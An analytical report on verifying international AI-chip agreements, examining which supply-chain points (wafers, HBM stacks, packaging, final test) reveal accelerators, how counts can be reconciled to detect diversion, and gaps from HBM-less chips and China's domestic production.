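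Another processor planned for the Feynman systems could be harder to recognise than the GPU. Patel and colleagues report that LP40, the next processor in the line Nvidia took over from Groq, will use TSMC's 3 nm process and that the plans include SK hynix DRAM bonded directly onto the chip. The current processor in that line has no HBM, and the bonded DRAM would add memory without separate HBM stacks. An inspector who counted only HBM would find Feynman's GPUs but miss the LP40s working alongside them.

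## December 2026: which supply-chain points see more and which see less

Proposals for international agreements on AI chips go into detail about who would inspect factories and data centres, but contain much less about how an inspector would recognise an accelerator during production. Their assumptions about this are based mostly on designs from 2023 and 2024. Some still hold, but others are already wrong for chips that Nvidia makes today.

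### How the proposals identify an AI chip

In their draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues define AI chips by purpose, as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI computations, and leave the exact definition to an annex that negotiators would have to write. Only their notes mention matrix units and large HBM capacity, as features that identify current chips "as a snapshot", and they expect designs to change. They would start by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly.

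The draft's procedure for updating technical definitions could be slow. The treaty's technical body would propose a change, and either the United States or China could veto it. The body's director could immediately change some other limits for 30 days, such as the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, but not the definition of an AI chip. If designers dropped HBM, inspectors might have to keep using it as a marker of AI chips while the two governments negotiated.

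Inside data centres, the draft avoids the problem by requiring monitoring for any cluster with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s, whatever chips it contains. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes, so two GPUs with more than a terabyte each, which Tom's Hardware expects Feynman to have, would exceed it. A capacity test works for finished chips with known specifications, but not for wafers.

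*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* borrows its definition from US export controls, which consider total performance, performance per unit area, and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres. Total performance stays the same however a designer arranges the dies, so this definition should last longer than one based on HBM. But nobody can measure performance until the chip runs, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to transistor counts. An agreement probably needs both physical markers to follow parts through the factories and a performance test to decide which finished chips count.

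The same work recommends tracking chips from fabrication "if this remains a tight bottleneck", because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the leading AI chips. The bottleneck is still tight, but a list of those plants would leave out the memory makers' stacking lines and the packaging houses, where much of the evidence for recognising AI accelerators is now found.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That still gives a reasonable maximum for wafers, but it is less useful for accelerators because each one now needs more foundry silicon. If a Feynman GPU has 16 base dies of 120 square millimetres each, the base dies alone take up 1,920 square millimetres, more than twice the area of the H100's compute die.

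#### What can a foundry or inspector learn from the silicon?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC have "significant visibility into chip design" and suggests inferring a chip's performance from its design or from a teardown. The Bureau of Industry and Security was more doubtful about foundries, partly because a foundry's contract may forbid it from analysing the customer's design file. A treaty could override such contracts, but the foundry would still lack the designs of dies made by other companies, and modern accelerators often combine dies from several companies.

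Inspecting the finished chip is harder still. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and that no one can prove two chips are identical. They are mainly concerned about hidden circuits that could defeat an agreement's safeguards. An inspector who only wants to count accelerators needs much less detail, and an X-ray may be enough.

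Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors would follow every new AI accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They say their analysis does not depend on the type of accelerator, and they exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs. But inspectors would still have to decide which wafers are for accelerators before following them. Only three of the eight proposals they compare include inspections of chip fabs.

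Their argument relies more on supplier concentration than on markers. They see no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a similar scale or yield, and HBM and advanced logic also come from only a few firms. If tracking failed, governments could, as a last resort, halt production at these few plants. This wouldn't require recognising individual chips, so new designs do little to weaken the option. It would be very expensive, though, because the same fabs make processors for phones and servers.

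### Visibility from 2023 to 2028

In the table, "high" means a firm or inspector could identify and count nearly all the accelerators passing through that point. "Medium" means they could recognise only some designs, or count a part that goes mostly into accelerators. "Low" means little at that point distinguishes accelerators from other products. The 2028 ratings assume that companies build what they have announced.

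| Supply-chain point | 2023 | December 2026 | 2028 designs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute wafers | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Stacking and custom memory spread the telltale circuits over several dies |
| Base-die wafers | Medium | Medium | High if custom | Each stack has one base die, but a standard one fits any HBM4 product |
| DRAM wafers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Vias identify HBM wafers but not the chip they are for |
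| Stack assembly | Medium | Medium | High if custom | Finished stacks are easy to count, and custom ones fit few processors |
| Bonding lines | Low | Low | Medium | CPUs share these lines, but more accelerators will use them |
| 2.5D packaging | High | High | High, with more gaps | HBM and logic still meet here, but some designs avoid this step |
| Optical parts | Low | Low | Low | Most go into network equipment |
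| Final test | High | High | High | Each product needs its own test, whatever memory it uses |

Base-die wafers have the same rating in 2023 and 2026 because the move to foundries changed who counts them but not how much they reveal about the final product.

Final test deserves more attention than the proposals give it. The tester has to run a program written for the particular product, so the test identifies the chip and can measure how fast it works. This is the earliest step where an inspector could apply a performance definition directly. Final test also covers accelerators without HBM.

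Testing comes late, so someone could remove dies or memory before they reach the tester. A firm could also send finished packages to an undeclared test site, or test a chip with some circuits switched off and restore them afterwards. Independent tests of a sample, such as those the United States requires for some chips going to China, would help detect false results but not missing packages.

### Reconciling four counts

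Counts from different points are most useful together. Suppose an accelerator has one compute die and eight HBM stacks, and the firms report these invented figures for one quarter:

| What the firms count | Number | Enough for how many accelerators? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good base dies made | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | TSMC |
| HBM stacks shipped to the packager | 800,000 | 100,000 | SK hynix |
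| Good compute dies sent to the packager | 100,000 | 100,000 | TSMC |
| Accelerator packages finished | 95,000 | 95,000 | Packager |

There were 200,000 more base dies than shipped stacks. SK hynix attributes the difference to 100,000 failures in stacking, 50,000 stacks sold for other products and 50,000 kept in stock. The stacks and compute dies sent to the packager were exactly enough for 100,000 accelerators, but it finished only 95,000, leaving a gap of 5%, or 5,000 compute dies and 40,000 stacks.

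| Possible explanation | What the inspector should find | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap | 5,000 failed packages | The testing firm's log, checked against the scrapped packages |
| Stock | 5,000 compute dies and 40,000 stacks in storage | The packager's inventory, checked by a physical count |
| Diversion | Neither the failed packages nor the stored parts | The accelerator designer's receipts, compared with the packager's shipments |

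A 5% packaging loss would not be surprising, so the gap alone proves nothing. If the packager says the missing parts are in stock, that is also easy to check over time. If 100,000 more sets of parts arrive in the next quarter and the packager uses up its stock, it should finish 105,000 accelerators. If the same gap appeared for four quarters and the packager still called it stock, its storerooms should hold parts for 20,000 accelerators.

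If diversion is the explanation, the designer's receipts show whether the packager shipped accelerators that it did not report to the inspector. The receipts would not help if the designer were involved. The inspector would then need records from the server maker or the data centre, or would have to search for the chips.

A gap of this size matters for a treaty. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the limit above which their draft treaty bans training. At the same efficiency, 5,000 H100s would reach that limit in a little over two days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but might miss smaller ones, so they might miss one with 5,000 H100s.

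The packager's figures can also look correct when a company earlier in the chain cheats. If SK hynix declared 100,000 failed stacks but only 50,000 had failed, it would have 50,000 undeclared working stacks, enough for 6,250 accelerators. TSMC's base-die count could not reveal this, because TSMC does not know how many stacks failed. The inspector would need SK hynix's test log and the failed stacks.

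Those 50,000 stacks are of little use without 6,250 compute dies, so a secret programme has to hide two kinds of parts, usually at two companies. This is the main strength of comparing the counts, and it depends on the companies keeping separate records.

### One company with most of the records

TSMC alone could report on most of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate its share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. It also makes SK hynix's HBM4 base dies, does much of the advanced packaging, bonds AMD's stacked processors and makes the photonic dies for Nvidia's optical switches. TSMC will also make Micron's next base die, and perhaps some of Samsung's.

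An inspector with access to one company could follow a compute die from the wafer to the finished package and see whether the base dies for its memory had left the factory a few months earlier. An international agreement could cover much of the world's accelerator production through a single set of reporting rules.

But TSMC's new records add detail without adding an independent check. In the reconciliation above, TSMC reports two of the four figures. If it also does the packaging, it reports three, and only SK hynix's stack count comes from another company. In 2023, too, the memory maker was the main outside check on TSMC's H100 output.

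How much this matters depends on who might be cheating. Comparing TSMC's own figures would be a good way to catch an employee who steals finished packages, because that person probably cannot alter the records of the wafer fab, the packaging line and the test floor all at once. It would work poorly if TSMC's management, or a government with power over it, decided to leave some production out of every record.

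The best outside checks come from firms that deliver parts to TSMC or receive finished products from it. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many HBM stacks they sent, substrate makers know how many substrates they sold, and accelerator designers know how many packages they paid for. Where Samsung makes the whole HBM stack in-house, there is one fewer outside record before packaging, but TSMC still has to receive the stacks.

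Spreading production over more companies, as Nvidia may do by having Intel package some Feynman GPUs, would increase independence but make access harder. A total would be wrong if any one company refused to cooperate.

Access to TSMC is also a political problem. Scher and colleagues suggest using nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is useful for the legal side but less reassuring about trade secrets, because inspectors at TSMC would enter the factories that give the company its lead.

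Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from chip firms and their governments to any inspection that could reveal how leading chips are designed or made. Counting wafers, dies and packages needs less access than that, because an inspector can do it without learning how the transistors are made, although production volumes and yields are also commercially sensitive.

### A public fingerprint of TSMC's records

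*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that works like a fingerprint of its records. This would make the records harder to alter while keeping them private.

The records would use the electronic chip ID, which manufacturers burn into a die's one-time fuses while testing the wafer. It typically gives the production lot, the wafer's number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could damage the ID by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding tiny circuits.

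The commitment would work like this:

1. TSMC runs each chip's record through a hash function, which turns it into a short string. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different string.
2. It combines the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one string is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last string is its root.
3. TSMC publishes the root and keeps the records private.
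4. If an inspector later asks about a chip, TSMC shows that chip's record and the few strings needed to recalculate the root. If anyone has altered the record since publication, the result will not match.

With about a million chips, the proof needs only 20 strings, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The method is well tested. Google Chrome requires websites' security certificates to appear in public logs that use it, and those logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

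nacicankaya is mainly concerned about an insider deleting the records of smuggled chips. Two cases from 2025 give some reason for this concern. In August, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2 nm process. In December, US authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs to China. A root published before a dispute would be more credible than records produced after the dispute began.

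The blogger infers from industry practice that TSMC has a complete archive of these IDs. This is likely, since chipmakers use such data to find the causes of defects, but unconfirmed. The archive would also have to record which product each die was for, because a list of IDs alone would not distinguish accelerators from phone processors.

#### What a commitment cannot prove

The proposal keeps even the size of each batch secret, so outsiders could not use a published root to learn how many chips TSMC made or to check a production cap. Inspectors would need the underlying records, and they could use the root only to confirm that nobody had changed those records since it was published.

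A record that was false from the start would stay false. nacicankaya considers such a record far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had a reason to want it. That argument is fair for old chips but much weaker for chips that TSMC makes after a treaty is agreed, when a government might have a strong reason to keep some wafers out of the records.

Inspectors could partly test whether the records were complete by reading the IDs of chips in data centres and asking TSMC to prove that each one was in the tree. If 5% of those chips were missing from the records, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The IDs could also expose a false wafer count, for example if TSMC had declared 20 wafers in a lot but a chip's ID showed that it came from the 21st. Neither test would find chips in a data centre that inspectors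 did not know about.

The commitment also doesn't show where a chip went. nacicankaya acknowledges this and points to a 2019 proposal in which every company signs a chip's record when it passes the chip on. Harack and colleagues propose a registry of chips and their owners, which would serve a similar purpose. If inspectors updated the registry only during visits, each chip's identifier could be very simple. Harack and colleagues mention gluing glitter to the chip and photographing the pattern, which would be hard to copy.

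Stacked designs make it harder to count accelerators from die IDs. An MI300X contains twelve logic dies from TSMC, so twelve IDs may mean one accelerator, and someone has to record which dies went into which package. TSMC can do that for the packages it assembles, but another packager would have to make its own commitment. So would memory makers, because their DRAM dies and stacks would not be in TSMC's archive.

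### Accelerators without HBM

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is the clearest example of an accelerator that an HBM count misses. It generates text from trained models and keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor die, instead of HBM. Nvidia lists the LPU as one of seven chips in its Vera Rubin platform, all in full production. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts the price Nvidia paid for Groq's technology at $20 billion.

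SRAM is fast enough to make HBM unnecessary for this job. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, each LPU has up to 150 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than six times as much as AMD's MI455X gets from twelve HBM4 stacks. But SRAM needs far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so one chip can hold only a small part of a large model. StorageReview's *nvidia groq 3 lpx everything we know* (2026) reports that Nvidia pairs each rack of 256 LPUs with a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. An HBM count would therefore include only 72 of the 328 processors.

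TSMC's records would not help count LPUs either. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung makes them on a 4 nm process, which saves Nvidia's scarce TSMC wafers for other chips. Samsung's foundry could count the dies, and the firm that tests them could count the working chips. Nvidia plans two more LPU generations in the next two years, starting with the LP35 in 2027.

How much this gap matters depends on what an agreement limits. Nvidia sells the LPU for running models and pairs it with GPUs that have HBM. If the agreement limits training, missing the LPUs matters less, and the GPUs beside them would still draw attention to the site. If it caps all AI computing, it has to count the LPUs too. The US ceiling on DRAM bandwidth would not capture their main advantage, which comes from SRAM, but the limit on total processing performance still applies.

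#### Rubin CPX

Rubin CPX avoided HBM in a different way. Nvidia announced it in 2025 for processing long prompts, which is limited more by arithmetic speed than by memory bandwidth. According to Lockwood's *rubin cpx*, it had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the type of memory used in consumer graphics cards, and a speed of 30 petaflops with 4-bit numbers.

The chip would easily have met the performance definitions. Lockwood assumes the 30 petaflops relies on sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations and usually doubles the advertised speed. Without sparsity, the chip would do 15,000 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by four bits gives a total processing performance of 60,000, or about 3.8 H100-equivalents. That is more than twelve times the main US threshold of 4,800, and five of these chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

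On a production line, the CPX would have been much harder to tell from a large graphics processor. GDDR memory sits on the circuit board around the package, so the packager would have handled a processor with neither HBM nor the interposer that HBM needs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, but an agreement that excluded consumer GPUs would need a rule to prevent chips like the CPX from being exempted too.

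Rubin CPX does not need to be counted for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that it was absent from Nvidia's March presentation, and Lockwood describes it as cancelled and replaced by Groq's processors. Wccftech suggests that a version may return with Feynman in 2028 and mentions reports that Nvidia was considering HBM for it. If it used HBM, it would have the usual marker.

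### China's own supply chain

China's domestic production is the other large gap. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. But Huawei, which designs China's best-known accelerators, was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The HBM could have come from a Chinese memory maker, from stock bought before the US controls or from diverted parts. A count of sales by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would include the stock and the diverted parts but miss anything made in China.

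CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is the most likely source of larger volumes. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that the company plans to start making HBM3E, according to two people familiar with the plan, although as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) adds, from the same Reuters report, that production would begin within two months, with yields of 20 to 30% compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

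The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has already begun making HBM3E in small quantities. This is compatible with Downing's account, because small quantities are not volume production. But it means CXMT is further ahead than Tom's Hardware suggested when it described the company as barely able to make HBM2E.

The effect on accelerator output may be small at first because CXMT's yield is low. CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of usable ones. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to a memory shortage in China and to restrictions on importing equipment. A company with cheaper alternatives would probably wait until more of its chips worked.

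Low yields also make cheating easier. If CXMT declared a yield of 20% but achieved 30%, a third of its usable output would be missing from the declaration. The same ten-point understatement at SK hynix, from 70% to 60%, would hide only about 14%. An inspector at CXMT would have to examine a large amount of scrap closely.

China's advanced packaging output is harder to estimate than its HBM output. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese packaging houses have nothing like TSMC's CoWoS. But if Huawei's HBM sits beside a processor in the usual way, some company must be joining the two on an interposer or something similar, and that may well happen in China. The HBM shortage gives a rough upper limit on how many such accelerators China can build only if the source of Huawei's memory is known.

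At the other end of the chain, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips, about 5.5% of the world total. The estimate does not trace them to particular companies. It counts chips in Chinese possession, which can include imported and smuggled ones, so it is weak evidence of how many China makes.

The problem for US export controls will grow as Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers, because only imported machines and memory stacks leave records with companies outside China. Chinese proposals to bond DRAM directly onto logic would also remove the need for separate HBM stacks.

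Inspectors under a treaty would be better placed, because China would be a party to it and would have to admit them. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as an exception to the concentration they rely on, but still consider monitoring feasible. Their draft would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Inspectors could use the same markers in a Chinese memory fab or packaging plant as elsewhere.

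Undeclared production would remain the main worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could covertly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A more realistic concern is that a plant that openly makes phone processors could run some accelerator wafers among them, or that a known memory fab could do the same with HBM. Harack and colleagues point out that secret production would make any accounting based on known chips misleading, although a country that spends heavily on declared production has less money and fewer engineers left for a hidden programme.
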